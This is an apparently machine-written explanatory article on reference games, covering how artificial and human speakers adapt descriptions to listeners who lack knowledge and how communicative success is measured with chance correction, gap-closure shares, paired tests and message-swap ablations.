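# How AI speakers adapt their messages to listeners who know less, and how communicative success is measured

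## The reference game and the listener who knows less

In a reference game, a speaker describes one item from a set, and a listener tries to identify it from the description. Psychologists have used such games since the 1960s to study how people refer to things in conversation, and computer scientists later adopted them to study communication among artificial agents and between agents and people. The outcome is easy to observe because the listener picks either the right item or a wrong one. Most versions assume that both players know the same words and concepts. A smaller body of work pairs a knowledgeable speaker with a listener who lacks some of the speaker's knowledge, as when a doctor talks to a patient.

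*She adapts to her student* (Greco, Bagade and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which the listener sees four similar-looking pictures, two with broccoli and two with carrots, and the speaker has to describe one of the broccoli pictures. Both players are neural networks trained on captioned photographs. The researchers trained the speaker on every category in the collection, but gave the listener photographs that included carrots and no broccoli. When researchers in this field write that an artificial listener does not "know" broccoli, they mean only that its training contained no examples of it.

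Suppose the speaker writes "a plate of broccoli". The description is true, but a listener trained on broccoli could use it only to rule out the two carrot pictures, and would then have to guess between the other two. A listener not trained on broccoli would do worse. It chooses the picture for which it estimates the sentence is the most probable caption, and a word that its training never linked to any image provides little basis for those estimates. The speaker must therefore mention something that distinguishes this plate from the other plate of broccoli, in terms that the listener's training covered. "Green clumps on a white plate, next to a fork" might do both.

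### The parts of the game and its variants

The target is the item that the speaker must convey, and the distractors are the other candidates. The speaker's description is the message. The listener responds by choosing a candidate, and in many versions one or both players are then told whether the choice was right.

The difficulty of the game depends largely on the distractors. A rough description is often enough when they are drawn at random, but Greco and colleagues deliberately chose similar pictures. What the speaker can see also matters. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, distinguishes games in which the speaker sees every candidate from games in which it sees only the target. A speaker that sees the distractors can write a message that rules them out, while one that sees only the target has to write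 a message that would work against the distractors that usually occur. In the broccoli game, the speaker starts with only the target. Each picture the listener wrongly picks is added to the speaker's memory, so the speaker learns which pictures compete with the target only from the listener's mistakes.

Some games have no distractors. The listener tries to reconstruct the target from the message, and the score measures how close the reconstruction is to the target. Denamganaï points out that this score doesn't measure whether the same message would also have fit something else.

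In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), an artificial listener can decline to act on an English description that it finds too unclear. The speaker earns 1 point when the listener picks the target and loses 1 when it picks a distractor. If the listener declines, the speaker loses less than 1 point, so vague messages are discouraged but penalized less than misleading ones. The listener can also teach the speaker by returning a correct caption of the target. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), both agents receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the listener is shown the target after a failure.

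A single round shows only the abilities a speaker starts with, so repeated rounds are needed to show whether the speaker learns from its partner. Greco and colleagues ran ten turns on the same four pictures, with each picture as the target once per turn, so one speaker sent forty messages to one listener.

The speaker may also face several listeners. In *Know your audience* (2022), one speaker captions a picture for two listeners, and its reward is the difference between their results. The rule comes from the board game Dixit, which rewards a clue that only some players understand. Toquebiau and colleagues pair up agents from a population, and each agent speaks in some rounds and listens in others.

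Messages in a reference game can go one way or both ways. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, compared people with vision-language models, which process both images and text, on a game called PhotoBook. Two partners each hold a private set of three pictures and chat over several rounds until they can say which ones they share. Dialogue matters a good deal to a listener who knows less, because they can ask what a word means. When messages go one way, the speaker has to anticipate what the listener won't understand.

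### From lantern signals to neural networks

The philosopher David Lewis supplied the theory behind the game in *Convention*, published in 1969. He wanted to explain how a signal with no meaning of its own can acquire one. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, set out his idea with Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops will come by land or by sea. Revere, who must organise the defence, sees only the lanterns that the sexton hangs in the belfry. The sexton can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse, and Revere can read them either way:

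| | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the sexton and to Revere. Two codes work equally well, and neither man gains by departing from the shared code on his own. The lanterns themselves give no reason to prefer either code, so each man's choice depends on what he expects his partner to do. For Lewis, those mutual expectations are the meaning of the signal. Denamganaï notes that the referential games researchers now run with neural networks descend from this one.

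Psychologists came to the reference game through experiments on conversation. In the mid-1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to describe a row of four abstract figures so that a partner could put the same figures in the same order. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, recount that one figure was first called "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after several repetitions, "the martini". The average description shrank from ten words to two when the partner answered, but speakers who talked into a tape recorder for future partners did not shorten their descriptions.

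Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, let both partners talk freely. They tested eight pairs of Stanford students. An opaque screen separated the partners, who each had the same 12 tangram figures, silhouettes made from seven geometric pieces. One partner, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the figures in a given order, and each pair did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures. One director first described a figure as a person who was ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

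These students were equals, and none of them had a ready name for the figures. Each pair's later descriptions were short because they built on ones the pair had already agreed on. Messages can therefore change over repeated rounds even when neither partner knows less than the other, so a change between unequal partners is not necessarily a response to the gap in knowledge.

Artificial players appeared in the 1990s, when Luc Steels and others simulated the origins of language by having software agents play "language games" with one another. Over the past decade researchers have increasingly built the agents from neural networks. Toquebiau and colleagues work in this tradition, with agents that start without any human language and have to settle on a shared set of symbols, as the sexton and Revere must settle on a code. Greco and colleagues belong to a different line of work, which gives the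 networks English to begin with, so researchers can read the messages and check whether a speaker has swapped a hard word for an easier one.

### Four ways to know less

In every reference game, the speaker knows which item is the target and sends a message to tell the listener, who does not. A listener with a knowledge gap also lacks something needed to make full use of that message. Knowledge gaps take four forms, and each needs a different remedy.

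The listener in the broccoli game has no experience of broccoli and so lacks the concept. A synonym would not help, so the speaker has to describe visible features such as colour and surroundings.

Another listener may know the thing but not the *word*, like a patient who has had many nosebleeds but never heard of epistaxis, and then a plainer word is enough. Greco and colleagues use this distinction to separate their own work from a study by Bao and colleagues, whose listener had gaps in its vocabulary. In practice the two gaps often overlap. A network that saw no pictures of a category will seldom have seen its name in captions, so a missing concept tends to come with a missing word, though a word can be missing on its own. The listeners in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) lack both concepts and words, because each learned from a single subject area, such as food or vehicles,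 and so missed the images and much of the vocabulary of the others.

Poorer perception is a separate problem. In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (2019), each group of artificial listeners has trouble with one type of attribute in pictures of birds, and one group is in effect colour-blind. For that group, "spotted belly" would be a better clue than "brown back", even though the colour might be more distinctive to the other listeners.

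A listener with a full vocabulary and good eyesight can still lack information about the scene. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave the two partners the same figures in different orders, so a director could not identify a figure to his partner by its place in his own layout. In PhotoBook, both partners lack information because neither sees the other's pictures. A speaker can adapt to a listener's missing information by leaving out whatever only the speaker can see, or by supplying the missing facts first.

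### Why a true and precise message can fail

Older theories of reference defined precision exactly. In 1970 the psychologist David Olson described reference as choosing an expression just sufficient to separate the intended item from the alternatives. If "the circle" and "the small figure" each fit two shapes in a set, the speaker must say "the small circle", which is enough. Clark and Bangerter object that this account is "addressee-blind" because it considers the set of alternatives but not what the speaker believes about the addressee.

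They replaced it with common ground, the information that both partners have and have grounds to treat as shared. They argued that a description succeeds when the listener can readily work out the item from common ground. "The plate with the romanesco" may be true of only one photograph in a set, which satisfies Olson's condition, and still mean nothing to someone who has never heard of romanesco. If Revere had never learned the sexton's code, the lanterns would have been accurate but useless to him.

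Communication can also succeed without precise wording. In a 1983 experiment described by Clark and Bangerter, Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick showed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, beside his budget director David Stockman. When the questioner said "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which man he meant. When he said "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 20% answered "Stockman" and the rest asked for clarification. "This man" fits both figures equally well, so the people who answered relied on common ground, specifically what the questioner seemed to assume they knew.

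### Speakers that allow for their listener

An egocentric speaker plans its message only from its own knowledge. It can still be precise, because it may see the distractors clearly. A speaker that allows for a generic listener predicts how someone with the same knowledge as itself would interpret the message, and rewords it if it predicts a misunderstanding. Rational Speech Acts, a probabilistic theory in which speakers and listeners reason about each other, is a common way to build such a speaker. A speaker that models this particular listener predicts how a partner with specific gaps in knowledge would interpret the message.

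In the broccoli game, the egocentric speaker might write "a plate of broccoli". The speaker with a generic listener in mind would notice that two pictures fit that description and write "broccoli on a white plate, next to a fork". Only the speaker that models the actual listener has a reason to drop the word "broccoli".

*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* compares versions of one speaker: a baseline that makes no prediction, a "self-aware" version that predicts what an equally knowledgeable listener would choose, and an "audience-aware" version that predicts what a listener trained on one subject area would choose. The researchers tell the audience-aware speaker in advance which type of listener it faces. The speaker in the broccoli game isn't told and has to adapt based on the listener's mistakes. This is harder, so success with a known type of listener does not show that a speaker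 could adapt to an unknown one.

*Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* reviews studies in which speakers adjust how they refer to things for children, close friends and listeners with a foreign accent, yet sometimes let slip information that only they have. Psychologists still disagree about how far people take a partner's knowledge into account, and the journal editorial *Models of Reference* calls reference "a key battleground" in that debate.

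Researchers often say that a speaker that models its listener has a theory of mind, which in psychology means the ability to represent and reason about the mental states of others. In work on reference games, the term usually covers much less. The audience-aware speaker's "theory of mind" is only a second network, trained to predict which picture a given type of listener will choose after receiving a given message. This network need not represent beliefs, wishes or the reason for a mistake. It could learn that one type of listener chooses wrongly whenever the word "broccoli" appears, without representing that those listeners have never seen any. Successful prediction is enough for the game, and the term should not be taken to imply more than that.

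When a speaker faces a listener who knows less, researchers can ask whether the message changes because of what the listener lacks, and whether the listener then chooses better. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. The directors describing tangrams changed their messages a great deal, but not because of a knowledge gap. A speaker might also learn to write fuller descriptions that help experts and novices alike, which improves the score without any adaptation to the novice. To tell whether a speaker is adapting, researchers need the same speaker to play with an informed listener as well, a comparison that Greco and colleagues included.

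The listener's results can also improve without the speaker understanding the knowledge gap any better. The listener may itself learn over the rounds, or two networks that train together may develop a private code, a form of language drift. *Know your audience* guards against this by training the listeners beforehand and then freezing them, so that only the speaker can learn. If a frozen listener does better on the same pictures, the messages must have changed. But the speaker could still find strange phrasings that happen to work on one particular network, so the wording of the messages needs checking as well as the score.

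## How communicative success is scored

The basic score in a reference game is accuracy, the share of games in which the listener picks the target. Accuracy means little on its own, because a listener who guesses at random among k candidates is right in 1/k of games on average. This chance level is 25% with four pictures and 50% with two, so an accuracy of 40% is a modest success with four pictures but below chance with two.

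Researchers can put games of different sizes on one scale by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the most that a listener could gain over it:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

When scores are corrected for chance, random guessing gives 0 on average, a perfect record gives 1, and a listener who does worse than guessing gets a negative score. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well multimodal models understand audiovisual art, uses this correction because its questions have different numbers of answer options. With four options, a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts a third of a point.

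If the listener guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the corrected score equals the share of games in which it knew. If it has partial knowledge, the score overstates that share. In the broccoli game, a listener that always rules out the two carrot pictures and then guesses will average 50%, or 33% after correction, without knowing which picture is the target.

Correcting for guessing matters most when blind guesses are often right. In the PhotoBook games that Imai and colleagues ran, a pair could earn up to 18 points for correctly labelling pictures as shared or not shared, and blind guessing would earn about 9. Pairs of people averaged 16.62 points, and pairs of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 15.02. These scores are 92% and 83% of the maximum, but 85% and 67% after the correction.

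### The accuracy gap and the two-by-two test

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of listeners who have the relevant knowledge minus that of listeners who lack it. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, listeners chose among six pictures. Given human-written descriptions, they found the target in 83% of games from the subject area they had trained on and 19% of games from other areas. This 64-point gap is nearly as large as it could be, since 19% is barely above chance.

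When a speaker adapts its messages to the novice, the share of the gap that it closes is the novice's gain divided by the original gap:

share closed = (novice accuracy with adapted messages − novice accuracy with ordinary messages) / original gap

A made-up example, numbers included, shows how these scores relate. A listener chooses among four images, and the speaker can write its messages in three ways.

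| Invented example | Informed listeners | Novices | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Adapted messages | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
| Clearer messages | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

Adapted messages raise the novices' chance-corrected score by 20 points, to 47%. The gap between novices and informed listeners was 50 points, so the share closed is 20/50, or 40%. The gap itself shrank by 44%, to 28 points, because the informed listeners also lost 2 points. The share closed counts only the novices' gain, so a speaker gets no credit for confusing people who understood it before.

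*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods of choosing which written request a robot should send to a human helper. Requests from the first method led to success for 87.5% of informed helpers and 25% of uninformed ones. With the second method, the figure was 62.5% for both groups. This eliminated the 62.5-point gap, but 25 points of the reduction came from informed helpers doing worse. By the formula above, the second method closed only 60% of the gap, the 37.5 points that uninformed helpers gained. Each method chose only eight requests, so these figures are rough.

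In the invented example, the "clearer" messages help both informed and less-informed listeners by 5 points, so the gap between them is unchanged and the results don't show that the speaker adapted to a particular kind of listener. The formula for the share of the gap closed would still give 10%, so that figure is meaningful only alongside the informed listeners' results.

The two-by-two test therefore pairs both kinds of message with both kinds of listener. It measures how much more the adapted messages help novices than they help informed listeners. This difference is 20 − (−2) = 22 points for the adapted messages in the table and 5 − 5 = 0 for the clearer ones.

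Studies often fill in only part of the table. Ekpo and colleagues gave both kinds of listener the same message, so their results measure the gap but don't test adaptation. They suggest that later studies vary the detail of the request as well as the listener's information. Averaging over listeners is also misleading, because the average can rise even when novices gain nothing. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, the speaker that predicted the reactions of a generic listener raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on subjects the listener knew, but left it at 19% on subjects the listener did not know.

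Even a complete table can mislead when informed listeners already score near 100%. They have little room to improve, so a message that is clearer for everyone will appear to help novices more. Researchers can make the game harder for informed listeners by choosing more similar distractors. If adapted messages leave informed listeners slightly worse off, as in the invented example, that is also evidence of adaptation to novices, because a generally clearer message should not lower informed listeners' scores.

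### Sampling error

Accuracy over a limited number of games estimates the listener's long-run accuracy. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of games. At 40% accuracy over 100 games, this is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 5 points. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors each way, here from about 30% to 50%. A novice's rise from 40% to 45% could therefore easily be luck, while a rise to 60% probably is not. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

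The 22-point difference combines the sampling errors of all four cells in the two-by-two test. If each cell contained 100 separate games, the difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, and a true effect of 11 points would be hard to tell from zero.

Pairing reduces the error without requiring more games. Some pictures are hard to describe to anyone, and comparing two sets of results on the same pictures, game by game, removes that source of variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general practice and shows that the error shrinks as the two sets of results become more strongly correlated. When each game is scored as a success or a failure, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the games where the two outcomes differ.

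Repeated pictures cause the opposite problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examines benchmarks whose questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. On two popular benchmarks, standard errors that allowed for the clusters were sometimes more than three times as large as those that treated every question as independent. Similarly, forty messages about the same four pictures in a reference game may give much less information than forty independent games. Standard errors are also unreliable in small samples. If a listener is right in 20 games out of 20, the calculated standard error is zero, which can't be correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal curve for fewer than a few hundred data points.

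### Measures beyond accuracy

Two speakers can reach the same accuracy while demanding very different amounts of effort from their listeners. The simplest measures of effort are the numbers of words and speaking turns. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a pair whose exchange about a figure shrank from 54 words and six turns to four words and two turns over six trials. In PhotoBook, people took far more turns than the models. Imai and colleagues counted 338 words and 74 turns per game for people, who exchanged many short remarks, and 800 words and 15 turns for GPT-4.1, which wrote long descriptions. A low turn count can mean that the partners understood each other quickly or that the listener had no chance to ask questions.

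The word novelty rate measures how much a speaker changes its wording between descriptions of the same thing. It counts words that the speaker adds or substitutes but not those it drops. A falling rate usually means that the partners are settling on shared terms, but it has to be interpreted alongside message length. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models rewarded only for success repeated whole messages, so their novelty rate was low even though their messages never got shorter. A good speaker may also need to replace words that a novice did not understand, which should raise the rate for a while.

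Listeners' time and effort need separate measures, especially when the listeners are people. Ekpo and colleagues recorded how long each trial took and how many moves, key presses or attempts the helper made. They also used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and perceived performance, and asked how clear and useful each request was. Low times and few actions don't prove efficiency, because a short trial may have failed early. In one of the studies, 206 of the 556 completed questionnaires had all six answers at the midpoint where the form started, so some people may have answered without much thought.

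Adapted messages also need to be checked for fluency. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, for example, the speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" for a listener trained on indoor scenes. Researchers often compare a speaker's sentences with human descriptions of the same picture, using scores such as BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. Before any adaptation, the speaker in that paper had a BLEU-2 score of 23.8 out of 100. Such scores suit adapted messages poorly because the human descriptions contain the words that a novice lacks, so a speaker that correctly avoids those words loses points. Human ratings avoid this problem but cost more.

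Truthfulness is harder to score automatically. CLIPScore is a common approximation, which uses a network trained on pictures and captions to measure how well a sentence matches a picture. Imai and colleagues also computed a contrastive version:

contrastive score = match with the target − average match with the distractors

A description that fits every candidate equally well scores about zero, however accurate it is. Neither version of the score can replace measuring success in the game. Imai and colleagues found no relation between CLIPScore and success in PhotoBook, where people had the lowest CLIPScores and the best results. A partner can understand a shortened phrase such as "the ice skater" even though it is a poor caption for anyone else.

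The measures most directly related to the knowledge gap concern vocabulary. Researchers can count how often a speaker mentions concepts that the listener lacks, such as broccoli. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* measures the share of words that belong to the picture's subject area, the share that belong to the listener's own area, and the age at which people typically learn each word. Adapted messages that led to a correct choice had fewer words from the picture's area, more from the listener's, and words that people learn earlier. This evidence about how the adaptation worked comes from comparing successes with failures, so it doesn't show that changing a single word would have changed the outcome. Researchers also need to compare any drop in difficult words with the speaker's messages to an informed listener, because the speaker might drop "broccoli" for everyone.

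### Whether the message matters at all

All of these scores assume that the listener uses the message, which researchers can test by removing or replacing it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows why this test is needed by distinguishing positive signaling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what the other agent does.

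Researchers trained pairs of neural agents on small games with payoffs that changed every round. Each agent could send a symbol before both chose an action. An agent's symbol came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plan. The researchers then trained agents that received random symbols in place of their partner's real ones. The agents' own symbols predicted their actions just as well as before, even though their partners never received them. This happened because the same internal layers produced both the action and the symbol. When the researchers used separate networks for the two, the link almost disappeared.

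To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues gave an agent each possible message in the same situation and recorded how its choice of action changed. They called the result the causal influence of communication. In essence it is the mutual information between message and action within each game:

causal influence = Σ p(m) p(a|m) log [p(a|m) / p(a)]

The sum runs over all messages m and actions a. p(m) is the probability that the speaker sends m, p(a|m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after receiving m, and p(a) is the probability of that action averaged over messages. The sum is zero if the listener would act the same way whatever message it received. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight.

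A reference game is less exposed to this problem, because the message is normally the listener's only clue to the target. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) says that success in such games depends trivially on establishing a code. Listeners can still get clues in other ways. In PhotoBook, Imai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 players tended to copy guesses their partner had revealed. Copying helped in the 56 of 150 rounds where both players happened to have the same correct labels. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points out of 6 higher in those rounds than in the others, while people's scores differed by less than 0.1 points. In a game with a target and distractors, the true baseline is the listener's score without messages. If a listener finds the target in 35% of games from the pictures alone, researchers should compare its score in games with messages against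 35%, even if random guessing would give 25%.

Deleting the message can overstate what communication adds. A network that always received messages in training may fail on a blank one because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages carried no useful information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a separate version without messages to measure what communication adds. Recent studies of language-model agents often swap the message for another realistic one. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares the original message with no message and with a neutral placebo in the same format. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) substitutes a message written about another question. In six of seven comparisons, the real message led to between 1 and 30 more correct answers.

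In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) study agents that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. To measure how much a message's content matters, they replace it with a message about a different problem. Any change in accuracy that remains is the effect of receiving a message at all, and the rest of the total effect comes from the message's specific content. On competition mathematics, messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, of which 8.3 remained after the swap and 6.7 came from specific content. With 60 problems, the uncertainty on the 6.7 figure runs from 0.4 to 12.5 points. On easier arithmetic, the total effect was −1 point, because receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2.

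A swap shows whether the content helped, but a failure can have several causes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes between a message format that cannot carry the necessary information, a sender that leaves out relevant evidence, and a recipient that misuses what it receives. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a machine needs, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely and the agents exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, both will correctly report 50% and learn nothing. A novice listener misuses a message for lack of a word or concept, but the speaker can fix this by choosing different evidence.

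Perfect scores can also hide disagreement about what a signal means. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had two agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light, the receiver opened or closed a switch, and neither saw the other's side. Suppose red calls for opening the switch. One agent sends "x" on red and its partner opens the switch; the partner sends "x" on green and the first agent closes it. Both always earn the reward, although "x" means red from one agent and green from the other. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, the pair ended up with opposite meanings like these. When a third agent joined, the average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1 after 10,000 further rounds. When a fourth agent joined groups of three that had learned together, the average reward reached 0.99.

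## How people adapt when their partner lacks the knowledge

People often have to refer to things they know better than their partner does. Clark and Murphy (1982) used the term "audience design" for the way speakers fit what they say to particular listeners, in *Audience design in meaning and reference*. Psychologists have since run many experiments on it, and they disagree about how much speakers adapt and at what point in planning a sentence they do so.

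### New Yorkers and strangers to New York

Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark reported the best-known experiment on the subject in *References in Conversation between Experts and Novices* (1987). They asked 32 pairs of people to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. In each pair, a director told a matcher the order of the cards, and both could talk freely, as in Clark's earlier experiment with tangram figures. Unlike those figures, landmarks have established names, which New Yorkers tend to know and other people often don't. Some pairs had two New Yorkers, some had one, and some had none. Nobody told them beforehand whether their partner was a New Yorker.

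Partners found out almost at once whether the other knew New York. One director described a huge building with a pointed top and called it the Citicorp Center. The matcher asked whether the picture showed it from the base. The director showed some knowledge of the city by naming the building and describing it rather than the photograph. The matcher didn't respond to the name and asked about the photograph, as someone who didn't know New York would have to. After two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from others 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They relied on this kind of evidence, not on accents.

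The partners then adjusted how they used names and descriptions, and whether they talked about the landmark itself or what the card showed. Two New Yorkers could use just a name, but a New Yorker talking to someone who didn't know the city needed a description, and could add the name to it. The matcher could find the card immediately from the description, and both partners could use the shorter name later. Isaacs and Clark found that experts supplied such knowledge and novices acquired it, which made later references more efficient.

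New Yorkers directed both other New Yorkers and people who didn't know the city, so the experiment could show that speakers' wording depended on what the listener knew. It is weaker evidence of how well a speaker can manage alone, because the novices could ask questions and learned names as they went. Some of the improvement came from them and not from the experts' choice of words.

A field experiment in Boston, which Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg reported in 1977, comes closer to isolating the speaker's role. A student named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians and asked the way to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. When he used a local accent, he got brief, practical directions. When he added that he was from out of town, the directions mentioned more landmarks and explained how to recognise the store. A rural Missouri accent produced equally elaborate directions, though he did not say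 where he was from. The pedestrians adapted before any misunderstanding had occurred, but they were guessing what he knew from where he seemed to come from. A Missourian who had lived in Boston for twenty years would presumably have received the same unneeded help.

### Objects that only the listener can see

Sometimes the speaker is the one who lacks information about the scene. Boaz Keysar and colleagues built an influential task around this situation, in which a speaker tells a listener to move objects around a grid and covers hide some cells from the speaker. In a 2003 version, both could see a cassette tape, but only the listener knew that a bag in the grid held a roll of tape. When the speaker asked for "the tape", many listeners reached for the bag. Keysar and his colleagues took such errors as evidence that adults often neglect what their partner knows.

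The speaker in that experiment was a confederate, an assistant posing as an ordinary participant and reading from a script. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, asked whether a real speaker would have said only "the tape". A speaker can see the covers, so she knows the listener may see objects that she can't. Hawkins and colleagues compare her to an owner pointing out her dog to someone in a busy dog park. The owner might say "the little terrier with the blue collar" even if she can see no other dog, because the other person may see several.

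They built this into a Rational Speech Acts model, which gives each possible description u a score:

score(u) = α Σ P(h) log P(target | u, h) − cost(u)

The sum runs over everything that might be behind the covers. P(h) is the probability that the speaker assigns to each possibility h, and P(target | u, h) is the chance that a listener who takes u literally picks the target in that case. The number α sets how much success matters relative to effort, and longer descriptions take more effort. The speaker is more likely to choose a description with a higher score.

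Suppose the target is a blue square, the speaker sees no other square, and one cell is covered. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the covered cell holds a square, and a one in sixteen chance that it holds a blue square. If the listener sees two objects that fit the description, he picks one at random. "The square" will then succeed 87.5% of the time and "the blue square" about 97% of the time. Without the cover, both descriptions always succeed, so the word "blue" is unnecessary. The model therefore predicts longer descriptions when there are covers, even though the speaker sees the same objects.

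In their first experiment, Hawkins and colleagues had people play a simplified version of the task with and without covers. Speakers spontaneously gave more informative descriptions when there were covers. The second experiment repeated the 2003 study, but some listeners heard the original scripted instructions and others heard an unscripted speaker. The scripts were less informative than a listener would expect from a speaker who could see the covers. Listeners made more errors with the scripts, but they made fewer as the game went on. This suggests that they thought harder about the speaker's view once they noticed how little help they were getting.

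Some of the apparently egocentric listening may therefore have been reasonable trust in a speaker who gave less information than she should have. The speakers' extra words are weaker evidence of audience design, because the speakers were responding to covers they could plainly see and never had to work out what this particular listener saw or knew. A fuller description is a sensible precaution with anyone who might see more objects than the speaker can.

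### A listener who does not understand "left" and "right"

Isaacs and Clark's novices could say that they didn't recognise a name. Srinivas, Landau and Wilson (2017), in *Adapting to a listener with incomplete lexical semantics*, tested whether speakers adapt when the only sign of a gap in the listener's knowledge is that the listener sometimes picks the wrong thing. They took the idea from an earlier study by Ferrara and colleagues, in which parents describing the positions of objects to three- and four-year-olds avoided "left" and "right", which children learn late, but used "above" and "below" much as they would with adults. Parents have years of experience with their children, so Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know whether strangers could make the same adjustment within a few minutes.

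Forty-eight people recruited online typed descriptions of a marked object so that a listener could pick it out from an otherwise identical one. The listener was a simple computer program. For half of the participants, it understood every spatial term. For the other half, it understood every term except "left" and "right". The second version chose between the two objects at random when a description contained one of those words and no other spatial term. Participants learned about the listener only by seeing which object it picked.

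There were 32 displays, each shown four times, for 128 rounds. "Left" or "right" would identify the target in every display. In ten displays, the objects differed only in horizontal position. In eighteen, there was another obvious difference, such as the target being inside a box. In the remaining four, one object was higher than the other, and people tend to prefer vertical terms for these regardless of who is listening.

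The table shows the share of descriptions that relied on "left" or "right" alone:

| Listener | First third of the game | Second third | Final third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands every term | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Does not understand "left" and "right" | 57% | 47% | 42% |

The groups had already diverged in the first third of the game, after an average of 12 failures in about 43 rounds. Averaged over the whole game and all the displays, the difference did not reach the researchers' strict significance threshold, so the evidence for adaptation comes from how the two groups changed over time and which displays they differed on. The adaptation was also far from complete. Descriptions that relied on "left" or "right" alone failed half the time, so a rate of 42% near the end means that the listener was still choosing wrongly in about one round in five.

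Participants adapted much more when there was an easy alternative description. They switched to phrases such as "the circle in the box", usually dropping "left" and "right" rather than adding to them. When the objects differed only in horizontal position, many kept using the words that had failed. "First" and "last" would have worked in every display, but people rarely used them.

One explanation is that the participants overgeneralized and decided that the listener could not understand horizontal position at all. Srinivas and colleagues proposed a simpler one. Their model gives each type of spatial term a weight, estimated largely from how often people used that type with the fully competent listener. To model adaptation, they added only a single penalty for "left" and "right", which was enough to reproduce the detailed pattern across the displays.

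A hypothetical example shows how one penalty can have such different effects. Suppose people prefer "left" to "in the box" by 3 to 1, and "left" to "first" by 30 to 1. A penalty that cuts the odds of using "left" by a factor of ten reduces its share from 75% to 23% in the first case, but only from 97% to 75% in the second. The speaker has learned the same thing about the listener in both cases, but "in the box" is a more natural alternative than "first". So a speaker who keeps using a word that fails hasn't necessarily missed the problem.

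The model doesn't represent the listener's vocabulary or why the listener errs. It only becomes less likely to use words that have led to poor results. The results don't show whether participants went further and formed beliefs about the listener.

### Speakers who do not adjust to the listener

Speakers also change their wording through priming, the tendency to repeat forms they have just heard. Loy, Bloomfield and Smith (2020), in *Effects of priming and audience design on the explicitness of referring expressions*, tried to separate priming from audience design. Forty native English speakers took turns with a partner, who was a confederate, to describe four-panel cartoons so that the other could pick the right one out of four. Half of the participants had a partner who was a native English speaker, and half had one who was a native speaker of Italian or Mandarin. The partners announced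 their native language before the game began.

In some descriptions, the confederates used full noun phrases such as "Tim" and "the ball" in every panel. In others, they switched to "he" and "it" after the first mention. Each participant heard 30 of these descriptions and gave one of their own after each. Participants became more or less explicit depending on their partner's previous description, and to the same extent with native and non-native partners. They also did not use more full noun phrases overall with non-native partners. If speakers try to help non-native listeners, who have more trouble working out what a pronoun refers to, they should treat the two kinds of partner differently in at least one of these ways.

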